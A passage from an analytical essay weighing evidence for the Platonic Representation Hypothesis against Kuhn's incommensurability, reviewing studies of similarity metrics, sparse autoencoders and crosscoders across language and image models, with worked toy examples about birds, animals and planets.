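Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and ignores how far apart the neighbours are. The contrast that Gröger and colleagues found could come from either difference, so You, Jang and colleagues (2026) designed a two-by-two comparison to separate them in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*. They compare relational structure (which items are linked, regardless of distance) with metric geometry (the distances themselves), each at a local and a global scale.

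For global relational structure they use the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. To build it, we add the shortest link first, then the next shortest, and so on, skipping any link between items that are already connected. In the earlier example of three birds, the distances were 3 from swan to goose, 4 from swan to duck and 5 from goose to duck. The tree therefore has the links swan–goose and swan–duck, and it is the same in the second network, where every distance is twice as long. A tree on n items always has n − 1 links, so the score is

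tree overlap = |Tᴬ ∩ Tᴮ| / (n − 1)

where Tᴬ is the set of links in network A's tree.

Calibrated neighbour overlap and calibrated tree overlap were both above chance for all 204 pairs of image and language models. Both generally rose with model size, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

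To bring in metric geometry, they keep the same links but give each shared link a weight that depends on how well the networks agree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log dᴬ − log dᴮ| / τ)

Here dᴬ is the link's length in network A, divided by the length that 90% of A's distances fall below, so that a difference in overall scale doesn't count. The number τ is the tolerance. The last two columns show how much of the original scores remained at each tolerance:

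| Tolerance τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because a link whose lengths differ by 10% gets almost no credit at a tolerance of 0.01. The first two rows are roughly what we would expect if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 10–20%. Differences of that size may not mean close agreement, because distances in high-dimensional spaces often vary so little that 10–20% could be much of the difference between a near neighbour and a distant item.

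The trend is better evidence. As the tolerance tightened, larger models gained less and less over smaller ones at both scales. So metric geometry converges much less than relational structure, and You and colleagues think this difference matters more than the one between local and global scales. The two scales differed mainly under the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, where 89.7% of the neighbour scores but only 40.2% of the tree scores were still significantly above chance. The overall pattern was similar for models of video and text.

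### Does calibration remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies reach different results largely because they use tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on neighbours, but neither agreement on neighbours nor agreement on spanning trees guarantees the other. The tests form a lattice in the mathematical sense, so Shi and colleagues call their proposal the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. On their account, the Platonic hypothesis predicts agreement on tests near the top of the lattice, but its main evidence comes from tests near the bottom.

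Shi and colleagues first question how much global structure the minimum spanning tree captures. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 85% of each tree in their data, and about 88% of the links that an image network and a language model shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. The remaining links join one cluster of neighbours to another. In at least 93% of pairs, the networks shared more of these remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number shared rises with model size. This weakens the case for global convergence, because only the remaining links carry information beyond the nearest neighbours.

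Their other objection is to the calibration. They give the average CKA for shuffled items as

chance CKA = √(Pᴬ × Pᴮ) / (n − 1)

where P is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its vectors spread out. If both layers have an effective dimension of 100, the chance level for 1,024 items is about 0.1. But the layers of a network can differ widely in effective dimension. When researchers calibrate the highest score over all pairs of layers, the threshold follows the pair with the highest chance level, even if the best match is between two other layers.

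Suppose a small language model has a highest CKA of 0.40 with some image network and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has 0.45 and a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 and 0.15/0.70 = 0.21, so the larger model now seems less like the image network. Shi and colleagues found changes of this kind in three of the four families of language models they tested. These are the average rank correlations between a model's size and its highest CKA with an image network:

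| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the Pythia family, the scores rose faster than the thresholds, so the trend remained after calibration. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers or only last layers, instead of searching for the best pair of layers, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

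This is a strong objection to inferring from the calibrated scores that global agreement does not grow, but it is weak evidence that global agreement does grow. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The account also failed one of its tests. Shi and colleagues had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the highest score, but it reversed.

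Even the trend in shared neighbours depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme activations before scaling each vector to length one. With that preparation, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layers were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without trimming them, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it is a reason for caution about any claim that larger models share more neighbours.

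### Agreement on links without agreement on kinds

Kuhn asked for a shared structure of kinds, not shared criteria for recognising them. Two networks that differ in their distances might therefore still share a taxonomy, as two visitors to the zoo might when one looks for long necks and the other for white feathers. Networks agree more about links than about distances, but this doesn't establish a shared taxonomy, because links between single items don't determine which kinds the items form.

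Imagine two models that each place six animals on a line:

| Model | Herring | Cod | Dolphin | Whale | Cow | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 40 | 41 |

In both models, the herring and the cod are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the dolphin and the whale, and the cow and the horse. Both spanning trees link each animal to the next one along the line. Neighbour overlap with k = 1 and tree overlap are therefore both 1.

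Dividing each line at its widest gap puts the dolphin and the whale with the fish in the first model, and with the cow and the horse in the second. The two models' larger groups share those two animals, but neither group contains the other. The Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds of planet overlap in the same way. If both groups are meant as kinds of animal, Kuhn's no-overlap principle forbids putting them in one taxonomy, despite the perfect scores.

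Other scores would register some difference, but none would show that the animals had been regrouped. When two nearest neighbours are counted instead of one, the overlap falls to 5/6, because the dolphin and the whale each have the cod as second neighbour in the first model and the cow in the second. Among a thousand items, a change to two would hardly affect the average. CKA is 0.79, compared with a chance level of 0.2, and most researchers would probably consider that good agreement.

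Scores that include distances can even rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose a third model places the animals at 0, 1, 10, 11, 90 and 91. It has the same groups as the first model but a wider gap before the cow. If we weight the tree links by the formula of You and colleagues with a tolerance of 1, the third model scores 0.41 against the first. The second model, which has the dolphin and the whale in a different group, scores 0.60.

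Researchers could detect the regrouping by comparing the groups directly. One method, single-linkage clustering, joins the closest items first and then keeps joining the closest groups. In the first model the dolphin and the whale join the fish before anything else, and in the second they join the cow and the horse. Shi and colleagues rank agreement on the results of this method above agreement on the spanning tree. Even full agreement on the groups would not show whether the models treat them as exclusive kinds or predict anything further about a new member.

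### Which changes count, and which inputs?

The first and second models have the same representation if we treat any stretching that keeps the animals in order as mere redescription, but then the grouping is not part of that representation. They have different representations if we may only move, reflect or enlarge the whole line.

Yao and colleagues make this point about the Platonic hypothesis in general. If every reversible linear map counts as redescription, convergence can become trivial, because a linear map can usually fit all the test items exactly when layers are as wide as many of those in the Wikipedia comparison. If only changes that preserve every distance count, networks with different widths and objectives will almost never agree. Neighbour overlap and CKA are between these extremes because they ignore rotation and uniform enlargement but not uneven stretching. Researchers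 who choose one of these scores are therefore also choosing what "the same" means, often without saying so.

The choice of inputs matters as much. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a standard for what fixes a representation's content, we may mistake spurious correlations for shared representation. Null calibration removes chance matches, but not matches caused by regularities in the test items, such as every swan being on water in the earlier photographs.

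The inputs used to compare two networks can also leave out the cases on which they differ. Without the dolphin and the whale, the first model has the remaining animals at 0, 1, 30 and 31, and the second has them at 0, 1, 40 and 41. Both put the fish in one group and the cow and the horse in the other. Neighbour overlap and tree overlap are perfect, and CKA is above 0.999. So to claim that two networks have the same representation, we have to say which transformations we allow and which inputs we compared them on.

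## Does agreement between networks show that there is only one scheme for them to have?

Suppose researchers settle which transformations and inputs to use, and find that better networks agree more, at least about which items are neighbours. One might infer that training brings every good network closer to the one best description of the world, which would leave no room for a rival scheme.

If networks agree, we can conclude that there is only one scheme for them to have only if the world causes their agreement. They might instead agree because they learned from the same data, because they have similar designs, or because the people who wrote their training texts already sorted things in the same way. Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but only the world's influence would give us much reason to expect the same agreement from networks with different designs and different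 data.

### Shared data and shared labels

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks and controlled how many training examples each pair shared. Some pairs classified photographs, some compressed and rebuilt them, and some were small language models. In nearly every case, the more examples two networks shared, the more similar their representations were. Large language models also share many training examples, because their developers use the same sources, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl's collection of web pages.

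The researchers also varied the task. In one experiment, all the networks saw the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels. In one pair, one network learned to name the shape and the other learned to name the digit. In another pair, both networks learned shape, digit and colour together. Across the experiments, similarity generally rose with the overlap in tasks and was highest when networks shared both tasks and examples.

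So how people label things affects how a network represents them, even when the things stay the same. This is some evidence against the idea that the pictures alone determine the arrangement. But naming shapes and naming digits are not rivals in Kuhn's sense, because a single network can do both. These experiments also used only small networks, and Huh and colleagues expect larger ones to have less freedom because they have to perform many tasks at once.

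Giving two networks separate data would not remove the influence of a shared taxonomy. If we divided a modern library at random and trained a language model on each half, the models would have no book in common, but writers in both halves would still call the earth a planet and the whale a mammal. Agreement between language models and image networks is harder to explain by a shared taxonomy, at least if nobody labelled the photographs. This agreement is fairly low, but it is probably the best evidence that the world itself helps make networks agree.

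### Networks that have learned nothing

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if training brought networks closer to one description of the world. They gave 14 language models from eight families 800 questions about arithmetic, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, recorded each model's activations at the last token of every question, and compared all 91 pairs of models. The average similarity score (CKA) was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for models of the same designs with random weights.

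Wide layers can inflate CKA, but they hardly affect neighbour overlap, which was also higher for the random models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435). Usama and Chang conclude that much of the agreement comes from the models' shared design and that training makes them less alike.

This is a good reason to distrust a raw similarity score, but we can't infer from it how much of their agreement the trained models learned. Two random networks might agree because both respond to something simple, such as the length of a question, while two trained ones agree because both respond to its subject. The trained pair could then have the lower score even though their agreement is more interesting. Comparing the networks on questions of the same length and format would be a fairer test.

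Usama and Chang also tested whether models that represent a question similarly go on to reason similarly. They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Representations were also more alike on questions that most models got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for arithmetic. In the middle layers, two models' representations were slightly more alike when their answers differed than when they agreed. Kuhn's third condition concerns what someone expects of a new case, and these results suggest that two models can represent a case similarly and still make different predictions about it.

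The size of the drop to 0.274 is uncertain, because Usama and Chang elsewhere report 0.917 for deep layers, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Their evidence that models share information without using it is even weaker. A classifier trained to recognise one model's correct answers was right about another model's answers 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers, depending on the questions used, but removing a signal this weak might change few answers even if the models did use it.

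### What the networks agree about

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, ask what the networks are converging on. Huh and colleagues had suggested that it is a table of how often things occur together. Bangachev and colleagues object that this table may differ between collections of text, and between text and pictures. They propose that networks converge on which attributes each thing has. On their model, a network's activation vector for an item X is

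f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros showing which attributes X has. M(X) gives each attribute a weight, ⊙ multiplies the matching entries, and A turns the result into an activation vector. Only Z is the same for every network. If the directions for different attributes are nearly perpendicular and there is little noise, two items are similar mainly when they share attributes. For example, if a swan shares three attributes with a goose and one with a trout, most networks will put it closer to the goose, but how much closer depends on their weights. This would help explain why You et al. found that networks agree more about links than about distances.

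To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of embeddings from image and text models. The resulting features usually gave higher neighbour overlap than the original vectors, especially between images and text. The evidence is only moderate because the models had at most four billion parameters and sparse autoencoders have the problems described earlier.

In another experiment, language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The loss of agreement was roughly proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency, so a word that occurs four times as often would have about half the loss. As a sample grows, the sampling error in its average shrinks at the same rate. The models therefore seem to be estimating the same thing from their training text, which could just be how English speakers use each word.

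Agreement about attributes also does not imply agreement about kinds. Ptolemy and Copernicus could agree that Mars looks red and moves against the fixed stars, and still disagree about whether it is the same kind of thing as the sun. The formula cannot show that one list of attributes suits every network, because it assumes this by making Z depend only on the item. The researchers found that features from different networks matched far better than chance, but networks can match that well without having identical lists.

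### When must networks agree?

Some results prove that networks must agree under certain assumptions. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) concerns networks that give an output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Here f(x) is the last activation vector for the input x, and g(y) is the vector for that output. Many language models have this form. If we compare each output with a fixed output y₀, we get

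f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x)

Suppose two networks give the same probabilities to every output for every input. The right-hand side is then the same for both. If f(x) has M coordinates, M of these equations determine it, provided that the M differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. So f(x) = Af′(x), where f′ is the other network's vector and A is the same linear map for every input. If the activation vectors also span all M dimensions, A is invertible. Together these two requirements are called the diversity condition.

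The condition fails for a network with two-dimensional vectors whose only outputs are "yes" and "no". Its probabilities depend on only one direction, so two such networks could give the same probabilities while arranging their inputs quite differently along the other direction. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues think that language models meet the condition easily, since GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions (*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, 2025).

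This limits Fazi's point that networks could produce the same tokens from very different internal organisations. But the theorem covers only the last layer, and a linear map can still change which items are neighbours. It also applies only to networks that give the same outputs. The older and modern astronomy models would give different probabilities for the next word after "The sun is a", so the theorem doesn't show whether they have rival schemes.

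Nielsen and colleagues also prove that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee similar embeddings. Suppose two networks both give a photograph of a truck a 99.99% probability of being a truck. One gives most of the remaining 0.01% to "ship" and the other to "horse". Their outputs are almost the same, but trucks may lie next to ships in one network and next to horses in the other. In their artificial example, the difference between the two sets of probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the embeddings stayed almost uncorrelated.

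They saw something similar when they trained the same design twice on ten classes of photographs. Trucks lay between cars and ships in the first network and between cars and horses in the second, although both performed about equally well. These networks had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which probably made such differences more likely. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks were more alike.

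Another proof concerns networks that learn by matching their representations of two views of a scene, known as joint-embedding predictive architectures. It concludes that such networks agree up to a rotation, but it assumes that the best solution is unique up to a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that this assumption generally fails if both views always show the same state of the world. The smallest case has three states and gives each a single number. The numbers must average 0 and their squares must average 1, which prevents the network from giving every state the same number. If the states are three equally common heavenly bodies, these are two solutions, rounded to one decimal place:

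| Solution | Sun | Mars | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.7 | −1.4 |
| Second | −1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both are perfect, because each always gives two views of the same body the same number. But the first groups Mars with the sun and the second groups it with the earth, and reversing all the signs does not turn one into the other.

Training pairs that join different bodies would break the tie between the two solutions. Each pair of the sun with Mars adds no error to the first solution and a squared error of about 4.5 to the second. The network would then learn the first grouping because of how someone chose the training pairs. Li claims that the original proof doesn't apply to the experiments behind it, partly because a caption describes only some of what is in a picture, but does not claim that the experiments were wrong.

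### Concepts that any good model must contain

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure that her concept is translatable into any other good model of the same observations. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations by a latent variable, one that neither of them observes directly. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

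- Mediation: once we know the variable, X₁ gives us no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If Alice's variable meets both conditions and Bob's meets the first, hers is a function of his. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share must be in Bob's variable, since otherwise we could still learn something about X₂ from X₁ after learning Bob's variable. Alice's variable is information that X₁ and X₂ share, so we can calculate it from Bob's.

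The temperature of a gas at equilibrium roughly meets both conditions. We can estimate it well from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about those in the other. So any theory that explains the connection between the portions must contain something from which we can calculate the temperature.

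The guarantee fails without redundancy. Suppose the two observations are single flips of the same coin, and Alice explains the connection between them by the coin's bias. Bob could instead use the result of the first flip as his variable. The bias mediates, and so does Bob's variable, because once we know it, there is nothing left to learn about the first flip. The two models make the same predictions, but we cannot calculate the bias from Bob's variable, because one flip is not enough to determine it. If each observation is 500 flips instead, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and the guarantee approximately holds again.

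There is also no guarantee if Alice and Bob predict different things, or if Bob leaves part of the connection unexplained. They also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept will survive in later theories. This may work for quantities such as temperature, but it is less helpful for "planet", because the theorem allows any function, including a list. With a list of bodies by name, we could work out from a Copernican classification which ones Ptolemy called planets, but Kuhn would again object that a list is not a kind term. So even if translation in this sense were guaranteed, that would not show that two taxonomies are compatible.

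### Agreement about what?

Two networks could also match perfectly without our knowing what either represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren apply to networks a problem that Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a network enters a certain state when shown a dog, and sometimes when shown a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, so that the network is wrong about the horse, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses, so that there is no error. Finding the same state in a second network doesn't help, because the same question arises there.

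Landau and Keren look for an answer in teleosemantics, the view that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. On older versions, evolution supplies the function, so networks would have none. Shea allows functions to come from learning as well. To apply his account, researchers would need to find out which later parts of the network use the state and how that use helps the network succeed at a task, which similarity scores do not show.

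A weaker claim survives the objection. Landau and Keren accept that the evidence is compatible with networks developing similar useful structures. They also accept that we can read Huh and colleagues as saying only that networks converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. We can test that claim without first deciding what each state represents. But a language model's observations are sentences in which people describe the world in their own terms, so a good statistical model of them would include the writers' taxonomy as well as facts about the world.

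### One civilisation's records

If someone in 1500 had trained a hundred networks on all the books in Europe, most would probably have grouped the sun with Mars, whatever their designs. Better training might have made them agree more closely. But they would have been about equally likely to agree whether or not a Copernican taxonomy was possible, so their agreement would have been almost no evidence that it was impossible.

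Many present networks also learn from photographs, which makes their agreement somewhat stronger evidence that no other scheme is possible. But the evidence is still weak, because the networks learn mostly from the records of what is broadly one civilisation, and people decided which photographs to take and keep. Training models on old texts alone is one way to vary the records.

Agreement between networks is stronger evidence that present models sort familiar things in much the same way than that only one scheme is possible. Shared data and designs don't undermine the narrower claim, because they would help explain why it is true.

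## Do some networks have concepts that others lack?

A mismatch like the one Kuhn described affects only a few kinds, so average similarity scores between two networks can miss it. To find one, researchers have to compare the networks piece by piece, usually by comparing features they find with sparse autoencoders. If one network has a feature for phlogiston and the other has nothing like it, the first may have a concept that the second lacks.

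### Matching two lists of features

The features in an autoencoder's list come in no particular order, so the twelfth feature in one list may not correspond to the twelfth in another. If both lists describe the same layer of the same network, researchers can compare the features' directions. They use the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features one to one to maximize total similarity. Directions in different networks aren't comparable, so researchers run both networks on the same text and pair the features that respond to the same words.

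Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that this second method finds partners for only a minority of features. The lists of features may have more in common than this suggests. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Lan and colleagues in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the features of different language models span similar spaces.

If a feature found in one network has no match in another, that is weak evidence that the second network lacks a concept, because even two sets of features learned from the same network don't fully match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its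 encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 features met this standard. For autoencoders with more features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Unmatched features can be easy to describe. One feature in the first autoencoder, with no close match in the second, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. If that feature had appeared in one company's model and not in another's, someone might have concluded that only one of the models had the concept.

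### Different features, same information

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. A little over half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them affected the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. But together, the unstable features from one run covered nearly the same part of the representation space as those from another.

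For example, suppose one autoencoder describes a plane with three features in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and another uses the three opposite directions. No feature in the first list has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the second, so by Paulo and Belrose's standard they share no features. But the second list's feature (−1, 0) is the sum of the last two features in the first list, and each of its other features is also the sum of two features in the first. Both lists can describe every point in the plane exactly. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features arise this way.

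Autoencoder features are less stable when there is too little training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features closely matched those from the larger run, and after 50 million, 29% did. Yet even the autoencoder with the least data reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one with the most. More data doesn't remove all the instability. In Gerasimov's main experiment, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Before claiming that a feature is missing from another network, researchers should therefore check how often it goes missing when they analyse the same network twice.

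### One list for two networks

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single list of features for two networks, A and B. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For each piece of text, the crosscoder takes an activation vector from each network and computes one strength for every feature. Each feature has two directions, one in each network's representation space. If the "swan" feature has strength 2, the crosscoder adds twice the feature's A direction when rebuilding A's vector and twice its B direction when rebuilding B's.

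If only A has the feature, its direction in B should have a length near zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, give the usual measure:

A's share = |dᴬ| / (|dᴬ| + |dᴮ|)

Here |dᴬ| and |dᴮ| are the lengths of the two directions. A share of 0.5 means the feature is equally important in both networks, and a share near 1 means it seems exclusive to A.

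*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the original Gemma 2 2B with the chatbot that its developers made from it, and shows that a feature that seems exclusive to one model can be shared by both. The standard crosscoder keeps its descriptions short by penalising each feature's strength multiplied by the sum of its two lengths, one in each model. There are two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive.

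First, the crosscoder's penalty can erase a weak direction. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its true direction in the original model has length 0.4, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Keeping the direction adds 0.4 to the loss through the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.4² = 0.16 in squared error. The crosscoder will therefore drop the direction, even though the original model has the feature.

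The crosscoder can also split one shared feature in two. A shared feature of strength 1, with a direction of length 1 in each network, incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each network, incur the same total penalty, so it does not favor the correct description.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues checked whether each supposedly chatbot-only feature helped explain the original model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features did so too well to count as exclusive to the chatbot. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and has no penalty on length. Most of its chatbot-only features passed the test. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several reasons for refusing a request.

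Minder and colleagues also added the missing features to the original model's activations and passed the result to the chatbot's later layers. They ranked 3,176 features by how specific they were to the chatbot. Over the first few words of a reply, adding the more specific half reduced the difference from the chatbot's own predictions by 50%, while adding the less specific half reduced it by only 6%. So in this case, adding directions to a model can supply at least part of what it lacks. However, the later layers came from the chatbot and could already use the additions.

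### Exclusive features in unrelated models

A chatbot and the model it came from should share most of their features, but Jiralerspong and Bricken made the first crosscoder comparison of models with different designs, including Llama 3.1 8B and the Chinese model Qwen3-8B. They changed the crosscoder to reserve some features for each model. Among Qwen's, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and among Llama's, one for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Communist Party feature made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully.

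Because part of the list is reserved for exclusive features, the crosscoder will report some whether or not the models differ. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, the new design found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore added an independent check. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature's direction, and strengthened the feature in both models. Another language model then rated how similar the resulting texts were. The two political features got the highest possible score for exclusivity.

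But most of the features in the reserved parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. Results also varied with the random starting weights. With the same settings, all three runs found the Communist Party feature, and two found the American one. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes, uses a stricter standard. It trains a second, "null" crosscoder as a control and accepts a difference only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features.

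Even the well-supported features are not clearly concepts that the other model lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken say their claim is about representation. Qwen has a direction for the party's positions with no linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still contain information about those positions. These features also aren't kinds in Kuhn's sense. Agreeing with a government is an attitude, and a model could acquire it without changing how it classifies things.

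### One list for many networks

Other recent work measures how much networks share. Ognev and colleagues trained one list of features for four language models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. The shared list explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders.

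They also trained a list on three of the models, froze it and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. This recovered about 98% of what the fourth model's own autoencoder explained. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) reports a similar result. A list trained on four models was used on a fifth, OLMo, without retraining the list, and it left only 10.6% of the variation unexplained. That figure covers only the variation that remains after a learned adapter converts OLMo's activations into a common space, so it may leave out whatever is peculiar to OLMo.

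These results make it unlikely that any of the models has many concepts that the others lack. They are less informative about small differences. Ognev and colleagues point out that averages over ordinary text give little weight to rare words, and a change in the concept of one kind of heavenly body could easily fit into the missing few per cent. Their training also rewards the models for using the same features. Their scores for how strongly each feature affected a model's output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models, so two models may respond to the same thing but use it differently.

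Two networks could share a complete list of features and still have rival taxonomies, just as they could if they shared a space. The two astronomy models could both have one feature for wandering among the stars and another for circling the sun, yet differ over which bodies are planets.

### A distinction that disappears

Some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to describe failures of understanding with linear maps. The simplest case is a map T from a space of three dimensions to one of two. It sends (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) to three vectors in a plane. Three vectors in a plane are never linearly independent, so there are numbers a, b and c, not all zero, with

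a·T(1, 0, 0) + b·T(0, 1, 0) + c·T(0, 0, 1) = (0, 0)

Because T is linear, the left side equals T(a, b, c). The map therefore sends (a, b, c), and every multiple of it, to zero. The vectors that a map sends to zero make up its null space.

Suppose T(x, y, z) = (x + z, y + z) translates the first network's representations into the second's, and the first network represents "shark" as (2, 2, 1) and "whale" as (1, 1, 2). T maps both to (3, 3), because it maps their difference, (1, 1, −1), to (0, 0). The second network therefore cannot distinguish a translated shark from a translated whale.

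*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) builds a theory of misunderstanding on this fact. In this theory, each agent, human or machine, has a space of values and concepts, and a linear map converts one agent's concepts into another's. A concept in the map's null space is unintelligible to the second agent, even if both agents have the same evidence and reason perfectly. These results follow algebraically from the proposed model. Amornbunchornvej defends using linear maps on the grounds that any smooth map is roughly linear over a small enough region.

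A different map may avoid this loss, however. T(x, y, z) = (x, y) keeps the shark and the whale separate, at (2, 2) and (1, 1), though it loses differences in the third number. Networks can also fit more features into a layer than it has neurons, so fewer dimensions don't necessarily mean fewer concepts.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) proposes a more general framework. An alignment map converts one agent's representation of the world into a form that another can use, and a transformation loss accounts for what the conversion loses. Takahashi presents this as a research programme and wants agents to process each other's representations without having to agree. One could try to measure incommensurability by this loss, or by how hard it is to find a good map, but a single number would combine two different problems.

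### Missing or incommensurable?

A concept is merely missing from a network if the network could acquire it without changing its other concepts. It is incommensurable with them if acquiring it would require rearranging some of them, because the new kind would overlap an old one without either containing the other.

The shark and the whale are a case of a missing concept. If we give the second network a third neuron that records z, the shark moves to (3, 3, 1) and the whale to (3, 3, 2). Each animal's first two numbers stay the same, so nothing the network had before has to change.

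In the two astronomy models, by contrast, the groupings of the sun, Mars and the earth conflict even though the linear map described earlier has no null space. The map swaps the positions of the sun and the earth, and applying it twice returns every point to where it began, so it sends no direction to zero. A null space indicates missing distinctions, but two taxonomies can conflict without one.

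To tell the two problems apart, we can teach the older astronomy model the kind "sun-circler" and check whether neighbouring kinds have to change. A fair test needs three copies of the model. The first would learn the new kind, and the second would learn a kind that fits inside an existing one, such as a comet with two tails. The third would only train on more old astronomy, to show how much the old kinds change with further training alone. The first two copies should get the same number of new sentences, and all three should keep training on some of the old sentences, since networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones.

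We would then test the old kinds by checking whether each copy still groups the sun with Mars and still predicts that a newly discovered planet will circle the earth. If these groupings and predictions change much more in the first copy than in the other two, the new kind probably clashes with the old ones. If they change equally in the first two, the cause is more likely interference from learning anything new.

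Kuhn claims that the neighbouring kinds must change, and even a large change would show only that they did. So we should repeat the first lesson with a penalty for changing any of the old answers. Listing the members correctly wouldn't be enough, because a network can always store "sun-circler" as one more label, just as we added a third neuron for the whale. We would have to tell the model that some unfamiliar body is a sun-circler and ask what else it expects of that body. If it learns to answer such questions well and keeps all its old expectations about planets, it was only missing a concept.

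## Do models trained only on old texts have a different scheme from modern ones?

The AI researcher Owain Evans coined the term "vintage language model" for a language model trained only on texts from before a chosen date. A vintage model and a modern one are the closest we have to a pair of networks trained before and after a scientific revolution. So far, tests have shown that vintage models lack later facts and words, but not that they sort things into kinds that conflict with those of modern models.

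### Which models, and which revolutions?

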